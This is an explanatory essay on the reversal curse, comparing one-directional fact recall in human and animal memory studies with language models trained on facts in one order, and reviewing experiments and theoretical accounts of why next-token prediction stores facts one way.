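When people answered a practice question wrong and then saw the correct answer, they seemed to do better on the other questions about the same triplet. Answering correctly gave no such benefit, and may even have done some harm compared with restudying. This would make sense if seeing the complete triplet prepares people for any question about it, while successful recall strengthens only the link from that question to its answer.

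Arithmetic practice gives a similar result for speed. Rickard, Healy and Bourne found in 1994 that practicing 5 × 7 made children and adults faster at that problem but not at 35 ÷ 7, and that practicing the division did not speed up the multiplication. People who know that 5 × 7 is 35 can still work out the division, so the finding concerns only how quickly they answer.

Rickard and Bajic later found the same with word triplets. After 20 rounds of practice, people answered the practised questions more than 650 milliseconds faster, and none of this gain extended to other questions about the same triplets.

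Rickard and colleagues explain these results by proposing that the first few successful recalls create a new memory, separate from the memory of studying. The new memory connects one cue to one answer, and with practice it becomes the main way to recall that answer. Someone asked a different question about the same material can't use it and has to rely on the original memory of studying.

This account also fits Waugh's experiment on word pairs, in which forward practice did little to speed up backward answers. Carpenter, Pashler and Vul, however, found gains in backward accuracy, which fit the account less well. Speed and accuracy may depend on practice in different ways, and heavy practice may matter more than a few recalls. Either way, study seems to prepare people for both directions more evenly than practice at answering does.

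### Do people learn the backward direction without training?

Psychologists who study both animals and people often use a task called matching-to-sample, which requires no words. A participant sees one picture, the sample, and then chooses from two or more others. Suppose a person learns to choose a green pattern after seeing a key, and a red pattern after seeing a cup. In a symmetry test, the experimenter shows the green pattern and lets the person choose between the key and the cup, without giving any feedback that could teach the answer. Someone who chooses the key has learned the pairing backward as well as forward.

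In 1982, Murray Sidman and colleagues tested monkeys and baboons for symmetry and did not find it. Most later tests on animals also failed to find it, while people seemed to pass easily. Some researchers concluded that only humans form backward links spontaneously, and that language depends on this ability. For example, a child who has learned which animal the word "dog" refers to also has to come up with the word on seeing the animal.

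In 2022, Thomas Chartier and Joël Fagot surveyed 37 of the human studies and challenged this conclusion. According to Navarro and Wasserman, the survey found two kinds of flaw. In many studies, the sample stayed on the screen beside the choices, so a person could look from the key to the green pattern and back, which would give a little backward training. In others, the instructions implied a two-way relation, which may have led people to ignore the order. By the survey's count, only three studies demonstrated symmetry, and only one of them, with five participants, suggested that it forms spontaneously.

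Navarro and Wasserman found a way to detect backward learning by the mistakes it causes. They showed people pictures of hard-to-name objects and complex colour patterns. In a one-way network, someone who saw object 5 had to choose pattern 5, but someone who saw pattern 5 had to choose object 8. On some of the pattern 5 trials, the wrong choice was object 5, which would tempt a person who had learned the first pairing backward. On other trials, the wrong choice had never gone with the item shown in either direction. A person who had learned only the forward pairings should do equally well on both kinds of trial.

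In the first experiment, 20 people learned one two-way network, in which each pairing held in both directions, and one one-way network. Another 20 learned two one-way networks, so nothing in their training rewarded backward links. In a second experiment, 20 more people learned two one-way networks, with a one-second blank between the sample and the choices. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

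| Training | Two-way pairings | One-way, no temptation | One-way, with temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One two-way and one one-way network | 92% | 81% | 55% |
| Two one-way networks | – | 71% | 54% |
| Two one-way networks, blank second | – | 75% | 58% |

People did much worse when the tempting picture was present, and 56 of the 60 participants showed this pattern. These errors are good evidence of backward learning because people had a clear incentive to avoid them. Participants saw after every trial whether they had been right, and those who scored above their group's average earned a bonus.

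The experiments are less informative about how strong the backward links were, since choosing between two pictures is easier than recalling one. Each picture was also sometimes the sample and sometimes a choice, so people got practice seeing it in both positions, which seems to help pigeons show symmetry too. But when Navarro and Wasserman gave pigeons an earlier version of the task, the birds did about as well with the tempting picture as without it.

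The blank second removed the overlap on the screen but not in people's minds, because they had to remember the sample to choose. Caplan and colleagues' experiments, which showed one word at a time, also suggest that overlap on the screen is unnecessary for word pairs.

A preprint, *Questioning robustness of a human proto-symbolic capacity*, suggests that symmetry in matching tasks is more fragile than these results imply. Its three experiments, with 165 adults in all, replicated symmetry with the standard procedure, but minor changes to the procedure greatly weakened the evidence for it. The preprint attributes much of the symmetry effect to people's assumptions about the task. An adult who assumes that pictures come in pairs will pass a symmetry test, whether or not memory itself works in both directions.

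### Macaques

Researchers can use brain imaging to test for backward learning without asking anyone to choose. *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference* (van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues, 2025) compared 55 people with four macaques using functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Over three days, the 31 people in the first experiment watched short videos that presented an object and a spoken nonsense word in a fixed order. Two of the four pairs began with the object and two with the word.

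On the fourth day, the scanner recorded participants' responses while most pairs appeared as before. In 10% of trials, the order was right but the partner was wrong. Another 20% reversed the order, half with the right partner and half with the wrong one. A stronger response to a wrong partner suggests surprise, and if this happens in the reversed order, it suggests that the brain had stored the pair backward too.

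People's brains responded more strongly to wrong partners than to correct ones, in both the learned order and the reverse. The responses came from language areas and a wider network in the frontal and parietal lobes, and the effect did not differ significantly between the two orders in any area. Two macaques showed no sign of having learned the pairs after the same three days. After two more weeks and about 960 further exposures per pair, their brains responded more strongly to wrong partners, but only in the learned order.

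Nonsense words may mean little to a macaque, so in a second experiment van Kerkoerle and colleagues replaced them with abstract shapes and made the size of a juice-like reward depend on the object. Three macaques now learned the pairs in three days, but again showed surprise only in the learned order. Another 24 people showed surprise in both orders, though more weakly than with spoken words.

Afterwards, people rated how often they had seen each pair. They rated correct pairs in the reversed order as almost as familiar as the pairs they had watched throughout, although reversed pairs had made up only 10% of the trials in the scanner. They gave much lower ratings to wrong pairs that had appeared as often as the reversed ones. People apparently remembered seeing the reversed order more often than they had.

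People's forward and backward links may have differed in strength even though the study found no significant difference between the two orders. The comparison between species is weaker than the human result alone because it depends on four animals. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that adults' lifetime of learning words and symbols could explain the difference between species. As evidence against that explanation, they cite an earlier experiment from their laboratory with infants aged four to five months. The infants learned that certain kinds of nonsense word came before a picture of a lion and others before a picture of a fish, and their brain responses showed surprise at wrong pairings in both orders.

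### Baboons

Baboons seem to learn more in the backward direction than the macaque results suggest. Chartier and Fagot (2022), in *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)*, tested 20 Guinea baboons that could use touch screens whenever they liked. The baboon touched a sample shape, which vanished, then chose between two others for a few grains of wheat. Each baboon trained on two pairs of shapes until it chose correctly at least 80% of the time.

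Chartier and Fagot then swapped the roles of the shapes, so that the old choices became samples. In one condition the correct choice for each sample was its old partner, and in the other it was the old partner of a different sample. Every baboon did both conditions, with different shapes in each. A baboon that had learned only the forward pairings should have found both equally hard.

| | Pairs kept together | Pairs crossed |
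|---|---|---|
| Average number of 40-trial blocks needed to learn | 42.0 | 77.1 |
| Correct in the first block, both pairs | 54.1% | 45.6% |
| Correct in the first block, better-learned pair | 66% | 32.5% |

The overall effect was small, and nearly all of it came from the pair that each animal had learned better. For that pair, 17 of the 20 baboons chose correctly on the first reversed trial, before any reward could have taught them the answer. When the pairs were crossed, the old pairing kept their accuracy on that sample below 50% for about 280 trials.

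This is incomplete symmetry after purely forward training, since full symmetry would have given about 80% in the first block instead of 66%. The swap also moved each shape to a new place on the screen, which is known to disrupt baboons' performance. Chartier and Fagot suggest that animals and people both store the pairing of two items and their order, but that people have easier access to the pairing.

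Van Kerkoerle and colleagues take the same experiment as evidence that baboons reverse pairs very little, because accuracy across both pairs fell from above 80% to 54%. Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement is over whether a weak backward link counts as symmetry. The macaque experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect of this size. Chartier and Fagot might well have missed it too if they had tested only four baboons and averaged both pairs together.

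### Do people rehearse in both directions?

Owain Evans, one of the researchers who named the reversal curse, has suggested that human memory may be one-way. His guess, which he called highly speculative, is that people who want to remember a two-way fact repeat it to themselves. Someone learning Spanish might think "casa, house, casa, house", which contains both orders. People can't easily recite a poem backward because they never rehearse it that way. If Evans is right, people can recall facts backward because they train themselves in both orders, much as developers might train a model on reversed text.

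This conjecture rests on indirect evidence. It would explain the backward deficit that Wollen, Fox and Lowry found with very fast presentation, which left people little time to repeat anything. It would also fit the one-way speed gains from long practice, since people who must answer quickly have no reason to rehearse the other order.

Other findings are harder to reconcile with Evans's account. If rehearsal produced the backward link, longer study time should help backward recall more than forward recall, but experiments in Murdock's style found the two equal at various presentation rates. Popov and colleagues showed each complete pair again after every answer, and for related words the practice still helped only one direction. Participants could have rehearsed the pair both ways but apparently did not. Evans's account could still hold if people rehearse in both orders only when a pair is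 new and arbitrary, but it would then explain less.

Infants and baboons can't repeat words to themselves, so they are a problem for any version of the rehearsal explanation that depends on silent speech. But the baboons' links were weak, so rehearsal may still account for some of the human advantage. Chartier and Fagot similarly suggest that people may name pictures and use the names to get back from one picture to the other.

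Rehearsal might also happen without words. After an animal experiences a sequence of events, cells in the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, sometimes replay it in forward or reverse order. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues propose that human evolution extended this replay to the brain areas that handle symbols. Reverse replay would give the brain practice in the backward direction without the person knowing. In that case, an experiment that only stopped people from talking to themselves could not refute the conjecture.

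The version that involves silent speech is easier to test. An experimenter could show the two words of each pair one after the other, have people repeat an irrelevant word aloud throughout, and give a surprise backward test. If people rely on silent repetition, they should do clearly worse backward than forward. Wollen and colleagues' experiment came close to this design, but Kahana explains its result by a shift in the second word's meaning, which doesn't involve rehearsal.

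## What happens when a language model learns a fact in one order?

A language model that learns a fact in one order can usually repeat it in that order, but in controlled experiments it almost never recalls it in reverse. The gap is much smaller for real facts. OpenAI's GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of a set of Wikipedia facts in the order of the source text and 74% in reverse, and most of this difference disappeared when the model reasoned before answering.

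### Invented people

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 write names and descriptions of fictitious celebrities, then paired them at random. For 30 people, every training sentence put the name before the description. For another 30, the description always came first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The training data also included people whose facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, in case these examples taught the model that such facts can be reversed.

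After fine-tuning GPT-3 models of four sizes, the researchers asked about each person in both orders, using wordings that had not appeared in training. An answer counted only if it matched exactly. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, got these scores:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

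The score of 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. On the reversed questions, the model scored below 3.3%, the rate expected from guessing at random among the 30 correct names.

Counting exact answers could miss a weak memory. Ebbinghaus, for example, detected backward links by measuring how quickly he relearned a reversed list. Berglund and colleagues therefore also measured how probable the model found the correct name after reading the description, and compared this with a random name from the training data. They tested 12 fine-tuned models, three of each size, and found no significant difference in any of them. In 11 of the 12, the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one. This pattern means little because all 12 models had learned the same 30 facts, but it gives no hint of a backward link too weak to produce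 an answer.

Unequal items can't explain the failure either, because it depended on the order of training. Accuracy on questions that give a description and ask for the name was 96.7% after description-first training and 0% after name-first training. This is the same control as showing some people stork–baby and others baby–stork.

Berglund and colleagues changed the training settings, repeated the experiment with a model from Meta's Llama family, and enlarged the data to 40,000 documents, with 100 wordings of each fact. None of these changes helped the models recall the facts in reverse. On the larger data, the smallest GPT-3 model got 99.9% of description-first facts right in the trained order and none in reverse.

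Another experiment used instructions instead of facts about people. Some Llama models were trained on sentences of the form "Answer this question with this answer", and others on sentences that gave the answer before the question. Each set had 1,100 questions, and the training data also included a worked example for 1,000 of them. On the other 100, models trained with the question first got more than 80% right, and those trained with the answer first got less than 7%.

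Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a negative result is hard to prove, since some untested training method might work. But the basic result has held up. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a billion-parameter model on forward facts alone and still found near-zero success on reversals.

### Models that learn the facts from the start

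A model might store facts differently when it learns them during its original training than when fine-tuning adds a few to a finished model. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work.

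Models learned these facts well in the forward direction. When the data included five rewordings of each biography with the sentences shuffled, models answered questions such as where a person was born with an average accuracy of 96.6%. Allen-Zhu and Li then had the models practice identifying people from their details for half of the people and tested them on the other half. Even when a question gave all six details and asked only for a first name, accuracy was close to zero. Larger models and data on up to 5 million people made no difference. Accuracy rose only when the training text itself put some of the details before the name.

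This result is stronger than the fine-tuning result in one respect, because the models had practiced on reversed questions, with answers, about up to 50,000 other people. They could have learned from these what such a question requires, but they still could not answer one about a new person.

A model might also fail because it does not understand how a relation reverses, for instance that if A is the father of a boy B, then B is the son of A. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this from the effect of word order. They trained small models from scratch on text about invented families, some of which stated each relation both ways. For the test families, the text contained only one of the two statements, such as "A is the father of B". Asked "Who is the son of A?", the best models answered B more than 95% of the time. This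 question requires the inverse relation but keeps A before B, as in the training text. Accuracy fell substantially when the question named B and the answer was A.

So the models had learned how the relations "father" and "son" correspond, but failed because of the order of the names. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair reversed question has to invert the relation as well as the order of the names.

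### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues looked for the same failure in facts that models had learned from ordinary text. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for a child. It answered correctly for only 33% of the pairs, even though they asked each question ten times and counted a single right answer as a success.

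The 33% covers only the pairs GPT-4 got right in the other direction, so the model failed backward on two-thirds of the facts it could state forward. Part of this failure might come from training that discourages chatbots from giving out information about private individuals. But Llama models without such training also did much better at naming the parent than at naming the child.

In their post about the paper, the researchers note that GPT-4 could sometimes identify Tom Cruise from his mother's name, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, if they changed the prompt. They expected it to fail more reliably on less famous actors whose surnames differ from their parents'.

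A more serious objection is that Tom Cruise appears in far more text than his mother does, and a rare name is probably a poor cue for people and models alike. Several people may also share her name. The gap could then reflect which name the question contains and have little to do with the order of training.

He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, found good evidence that a model's familiarity with the names in a fact affects which order of the fact it accepts. They counted how often each name occurs in the published training text of the OLMo models, then tested the models on four relations that hold in both directions, such as being siblings or sharing a border. OLMo2-13B, for example, agreed that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego.

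In general, the models accepted a fact more often when the more common name came first, even if that meant reversing the original fact. The order made no significant difference when each name occurred more than 100,000 times. The models only had to answer yes or no when given both names, so a rare name can cause problems even when the model doesn't have to produce a name.

The familiarity objection is therefore strong for the celebrity test, but it doesn't apply to the experiments on invented people. The models had seen none of those facts before training, and the direction in which they failed depended on the order of the sentences. For celebrities, familiarity and order are also hard to separate, because writers usually put the famous person first. Text about Tom Cruise may mention his mother, but few sentences start with her and go on to him. Berglund and colleagues rightly call their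 conclusions from this test tentative, since GPT-4's training text is not public.

Allen-Zhu and Li's test with novels is less open to this objection. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. Neighbouring sentences should be about equally familiar, and most serve as both cue and answer. But the test involves recalling a long sequence, which people also find hard to do backward, so it is weaker evidence about recall of single facts.

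### Picking the answer from a list

A model that can't produce the reversed answer can sometimes recognise it. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on facts about the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues' experiment, then tested them with open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The table gives the range of scores across the six models. For the open questions, the score measures how many words of the right answer the reply contained.

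| Order in training | Type of question | Name given, description wanted | Description given, name wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Open | 92–97% | 0–4% |
| Name first | Multiple choice | 65–75% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Open | 5–11% | 85–94% |
| Description first | Multiple choice | 24–28% | 22–31% |

After name-first training, the models almost never produced the name from the description, but they picked the name from four options about as often as they picked the description. After description-first training, they scored close to chance (25%) on both kinds of multiple-choice question. This is strange, because the same models could name the person from the description without any options.

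Lin and colleagues explain it by a tendency to start from names. When they asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer, the models began with a person's name between 71% and 100% of the time. This doesn't help after description-first training, because the models cannot recall a description from a name. One model, asked to pick a composer from four names, wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed *Abyssal Melodies* and chose him, although the composer in its training data was Uriah Hawthorne.

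Lin and colleagues conclude that models understand that "A is B" and "B is A" are equivalent, and that the reversal curse is mainly a failure of backward recall. Their results give good reason to doubt that models merely notice which names and descriptions have occurred together, because noticing this would help just as much after training on text that puts the description first.

However, even a strictly one-way memory can pass a multiple-choice test in the backward direction. The matrix that stores stork–baby and lamp–river returns nothing for the cue "baby". But if the question is which word went with "baby", and the options are "stork" and "lamp", trying each option as a cue gives the answer, because "stork" returns "baby" and "lamp" returns "river".

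A language model could do something similar if it has learned how probable each description is after each name. It could then check which of the four names best predicts the description in the question. To answer an open question this way, it would have to compare every name it has ever seen. So the options may help simply because they supply the forward cue. The failure after description-first training fits this account well, since the names are useless as cues in that case.

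### Thirteen models and 2,150 Wikipedia facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the gap for real facts in much stronger models. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact linked two things, and the subject was the one the Wikipedia text mentioned first. Direct questions asked for the second thing, and reverse questions asked for the subject.

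One fact was that three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The direct question was who the bassist was, and the reverse question was which band Paterson had formed with the three.

Calderon and colleagues first checked whether a model had stored each fact. They gave it the Wikipedia text up to the missing name and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers were correct. They then asked direct and reverse questions without the Wikipedia text, each in two wordings, and counted a direction as successful only if the model passed with both wordings.

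The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Among stored facts, GPT-5 did as follows:

| | Direct questions | Reverse questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 82.9% | 74% | 9 points |
| Reasoning first | about 95% | about 93% | 2 points |

Of the 13 models, all but Gemini-2.5-Flash did worse on reverse questions when they answered immediately. With multiple-choice questions, nine models did better on the reverse version, and the other four did about equally well on both. This fits He and colleagues' results, in which recognition became lopsided only when one name was much rarer than the other.

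Limiting the analysis to stored facts could have exaggerated the gap, because the test for storage has the same answer as the direct question. Calderon and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on all the facts, and separately for each type of answer, such as people or places. They found the same pattern.

Larger models store more facts but still have trouble recalling them in reverse. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model neither stored nor answered fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The share that it had stored but could not answer fully, even with reasoning, rose from 13% to 32%. In the larger models, the most common kind of error was failing only the reverse questions.

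Popularity affected recall more than direction did. Gemini-3-Pro directly recalled 84.6% of stored facts from the most-read fifth of Wikipedia pages, but only 63.3% from the least-read fifth.

Reasoning narrowed the gap for 9 of the 13 models. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not stored. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model find facts it has already stored. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) also found that reasoning lets models recall many simple facts, even when the question doesn't require several steps. But a model that invents a false fact while reasoning is more likely to get the final answer wrong.

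### Not stored, or not recalled?

Calderon and colleagues conclude, mainly from the multiple-choice results, that models store the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. If they are right, the remedy is better retrieval of the stored association rather than different training.

But their evidence does not establish a backward link. The test for storage runs forward, from the text before the missing name to the name itself, so it shows only that the model has a forward link. Multiple-choice questions include the forward cue among the options. Reasoning can also supply it, if the model lists several Scottish bands and checks which had Bobby Paterson as bassist.

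Allen-Zhu and Li describe a case in which reasoning makes up for a missing association. GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing out the given verse's number, subtracting one, and recalling the text for the new number. The training text supported recall both from verse to number and from number to verse, because Bibles on the internet print numbers both before and after the verses.

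A model might therefore have stored a fact in either a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, its weights contain enough information to work out the reversed answer, given suitable prompting or enough steps. Tests that offer multiple-choice options or allow reasoning show that this is often true. In the stronger sense, the second item directly cues the first, as "baby" cues "stork" for most people after a single study session. The best evidence for this would be a correct answer, given without options or reasoning, about a fact that the training text stated in only one order.

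The experiments on invented facts provide that test, and models fail it. Nobody outside the companies knows in which orders the training text stated each Wikipedia fact, so a correct reverse answer from GPT-5 could come from a backward link or from a training sentence that named Bobby Paterson before his band.

### Why real facts show a smaller gap

The gap most likely shrinks from nearly total to 9 points because real facts appear in many documents, some of which state them in the opposite order. Berglund and colleagues suggested this in 2023. Wikipedia facts are fairly prominent, and Calderon and colleagues use "reverse" to mean only the reverse of one Wikipedia passage. For example, an article about the bassist would naturally mention the band after him.

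Suppose GPT-5 could answer a reverse question only if its training text had stated the fact in that order, and that it then did as well as on direct questions. To explain its score of 74% on reverse questions, against 82.9% on direct ones, the training text would need to state about 89% of the facts in reverse. That seems possible for well-known facts on Wikipedia. For the parents of celebrities, the same rough calculation gives about a third, which also seems plausible.

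The way Calderon and colleagues wrote the questions probably narrowed the gap too. A reverse question needs a single correct answer, so they often had to add details. For example, the question about a film that premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival also named its director, Paola Cortellesi, so a model could get from the director to the film without any link from the festival. They also discarded facts for which they couldn't write a suitable pair of questions.

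Training on real text doesn't by itself close the gap between forward and backward recall. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) fine-tuned models on Wikipedia articles and asked questions in both directions about things the articles had mentioned in a known order. Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, got only about 5% of the backward questions right, far below its forward score. This supports the view that backward recall depends on whether a model was trained on the fact in both orders, although a larger model might have done better.

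The present gap depends greatly on the fact. For prominent facts, the best measurement found a gap of 9 points for GPT-5 without reasoning and 2 points with it, and models newer than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 may do better. For facts that appear only a few times, and always in one order, the gap could remain close to total even in a very strong model. These facts would include much of what a company might teach a model from its own documents.

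Researchers could check this with models whose training text is public, such as OLMo. They could search the text for real facts that appear in only one order, match them with equally common facts that appear in both, and ask the model about each fact in both directions, without giving it answer options or letting it reason first. If the explanation is right, backward recall should be close to zero for the one-order facts and nearly as good as forward recall for the others.

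## Why does predicting the next word store a fact in one direction?

When a text puts A before B, next-token prediction trains a model to produce B after A but not A after B. The simplest explanation of the reversal curse is that the weights that would lead from B back to A never get useful training. This is probably most of the answer. But models learn many abilities that nobody trained directly, and some small next-token models do learn to reverse facts, so a full explanation must also cover why most models don't learn to do this as a by-product.

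### What the objective rewards

*The Factorization Curse* explains the problem with a text of only two tokens. The model predicts the first token from nothing and the second from the first. Training then reduces the loss, which is high when the model gave the actual tokens a low probability:

loss = −log *p*(first) − log *p*(second, given first)

Suppose the training text consists of the pairs stork–baby and lamp–river in equal numbers, and each word is one token. The best a model can do is give "stork" and "lamp" a probability of one half each, then predict the second word with certainty, for a loss of 0.69 per pair. The loss doesn't include the probability of "stork" given "baby", so it stays at 0.69 whether the model would predict "stork" or "lamp" after "baby", and training doesn't favour either.

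In principle, the backward answer can be calculated from the forward probabilities. By the rules of probability, *p*(stork) × *p*(baby, given stork) equals *p*(baby) × *p*(stork, given baby), so a statistician with access to the model could check every possible first word and find that only "stork" leads to "baby". A model answering a question calculates the next token directly from "baby" without doing this search, using weights that training adjusted for other predictions.

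A text of three tokens can be predicted in six orders, and longer texts have even more. Every order should give the text the same overall probability, but next-token training covers only one. *The Factorization Curse* gives the example of a database that lists each soccer player's name before the player's position and nationality. A model could memorise every entry and still invent names when asked for players of a given nationality.

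*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) was the first paper to attribute the reversal curse at least partly to the training objective. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry tested this idea on training methods that usually reduce the curse. When they changed the training so that a model never had to predict A, accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could make the change.

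A backward link can still form without being rewarded. An autoassociative memory stores the backward link even if it is never needed, because learning each pair strengthens both directions at once. Whether something similar happens in a language model depends on how training changes the weights.

### What forward training leaves in the weights

Ma and colleagues worked this out for a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network used in nearly all current language models. Its input is an entity and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", and it scores every possible answer. The answer with the highest score is the most probable.

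Each entity has a vector with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, so it has its own column in the model's matrix for when it is the cue and its own row for when it is the answer. To score the answers, the model adds the entity's column to the relation's column. (It also halves the result, which doesn't affect the ranking.) The vector for the reverse relation, "wife", is the negative of the vector for "husband", so the model subtracts the "husband" column instead of adding it. This idealises the finding that relations between words often correspond to directions in a model's vector space.

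If the A entities are the wives and the B entities are the husbands, the matrix divides into four blocks:

| | Cue is an A | Cue is a B |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is an A** | A to A | B to A |
| **Answer is a B** | A to B | B to B |

Forward questions depend on the A-to-B block and reversed questions on the B-to-A block. Ma and colleagues proved that after training on forward facts alone, the B-to-A block gives every A the same score, so the model has no basis for choosing among them.

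The proof depends on which solution training finds. Many matrices fit the forward facts perfectly, but gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, tends toward the smallest one by a certain measure of size. A husband is never the cue in the training text, so nonzero numbers in the husbands' columns would make the matrix larger without improving any prediction.

Here is the proof's solution for two couples (Alice and Bob, and Carol and Dan), with all numbers multiplied by 12 to remove the fractions.

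| Answer | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan | "husband" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Carol | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Bob | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dan | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

To find Alice's husband, the model adds the "Alice" and "husband" columns. Bob scores 9 and everyone else scores −3, so the model answers Bob. To find Bob's wife, it takes the "Bob" column and subtracts the "husband" column, because "wife" is the opposite of "husband". Alice and Carol both score 2, and the two men score −2. These scores rule out the men but don't separate Alice from Carol. With 100 couples, the model would be right about once in 100 tries.

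Ma and colleagues also trained such a model on ten pairs. The weights matched the proof, and the model ranked the right answers to reversed questions no higher than it had before training.

This is nearly the same as the heteroassociative matrix that stores stork–baby. With vectors of this kind, storing Alice–Bob in that matrix would put a 1 in Bob's row under Alice and leave Bob's column empty. The main difference is that the simple matrix only strengthens the right answer, while gradient descent also weakens the wrong ones, which produces the −5s.

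As with the simple matrix, you can find the missing answer by reading the table the other way. Bob's row has a 7 under Alice and a −5 under Carol, which may be why models can often pick a reversed answer from a list when they can't produce it.

### Where the comparison with a matrix stops

Real language models differ from this matrix in at least three ways that could matter.

Ma and colleagues fixed attention, the part of a transformer that decides how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction, so that the entity and the relation always count equally. This is reasonable when the input contains only those two, but in an ordinary sentence the model has to find the relevant words. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) considered a relation that takes up two tokens. Under some technical assumptions, attention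 learns to ignore the uninformative token and focus on the entity, and the model still stores the fact in only one direction.

Both proofs also leave out models with many layers, which can combine information in ways that a single matrix cannot. The evidence for those models comes from experiments.

The third is that most names consist of several tokens. "Daphne Barrington" doesn't have a column of her own, so the model builds its representation of her from pieces that it also uses for other Daphnes. Ma and colleagues found that adding statements such as "The name of Bob is Bob" to the training text let a next-token model answer many reversed questions, but its accuracy was nearly 100% for one-token names and only about 10% for three-token names. Since the objective stayed the same, the improvement also shows that the empty B-to-A block results from the objective and the training text together.

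### Why practice on other pairs doesn't help

A model may not learn that facts can be reversed, even after seeing many facts in both orders. Zhu, Huang and colleagues explain why by analyzing how the weights change step by step during training, on data that include most pairs in both orders and some in only one.

In a simple model of next-word prediction, a table holds one score for how likely each token is to follow another, with a row for each cue and a column for each answer. Training on Tom → John raises the score in Tom's row and John's column, but doesn't change the separate score in John's row and Tom's column.

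For a one-layer transformer, they proved that the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained order. In the reverse order, that probability never exceeds 1/*M*, where *M* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so the model does no better than a random guess. John's row stays at its starting value because John appears in the training text only as an answer. What the model learned from other pairs is stored in the rows for those pairs.

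They then tested transformers with 24 layers. The data contained 200 pairs, 140 in both orders and 60 in only one, and every entity was a single token. Over ten runs, the models learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the 60 missing reversals. The models' scores matched the pattern in the theory, large for every direction in the training data and near zero for the missing ones.

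Zhu, Huang and colleagues point out that if the loss were changed to treat both directions alike, a model trained on "John is tall" might learn to write "tall is John". Most sentences don't have a valid reversal, and next-token prediction provides no way to tell which ones do.

### One person, two representations

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that standard transformers can learn to reverse facts with ordinary next-token training. They gave each entity and relation a single learned vector, so the model never had to process names. The training data included facts about one group of entities in both orders. For another group, it included each fact in only one order, chosen at random, and the model was tested on producing the other.

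The measure of success was mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first in the model's ranking and 0.5 if it always comes second. Models with 1 to 18 layers scored from 0.81 to 0.98. These scores are slightly inflated because they come from whichever point in training gave the best test score, but they are far above chance.

When Wang and Sun replaced the single vectors with two-token names, in which each token belonged to ten different people, every version of the standard model failed completely. They blame two weaknesses in how transformers represent entities:

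- **Inconsistency.** A model forms one representation of Bob in its early layers when it reads his name, and another in its later layers when it is about to produce it. If the model doesn't connect the two, what it learned about Bob as an answer is no use when Bob is the cue.
- **Entanglement.** People with similar names activate overlapping parts of the network, so learning about one person changes the representation of another. Suppose two names produce activity patterns of length 1 with an inner product of 0.4. A training step that moves one person's representation also moves the other's, by 0.4 times as much.

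Entanglement resembles crosstalk in a matrix memory, except that it interferes during learning. It can't by itself explain why models fail in only one direction, since overlapping names don't stop them from learning forward facts, but it may explain why they don't develop a general rule for reversal. In support of this diagnosis, Wang and Sun found that a model they designed to predict whole concepts instead of tokens did learn to reverse facts, and that it did worse as more people shared a name.

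Wang and Sun's success with single vectors seems to contradict the proof by Zhu, Huang and colleagues, but differences between the set-ups could explain it. In the proof, each number in the table can change on its own. In Wang and Sun's models, the scores depend on vectors that all the facts share, so a change made for one fact affects others. Zhu, Huang and colleagues accept that shared vectors could link the two directions, but they found the link to be weak.

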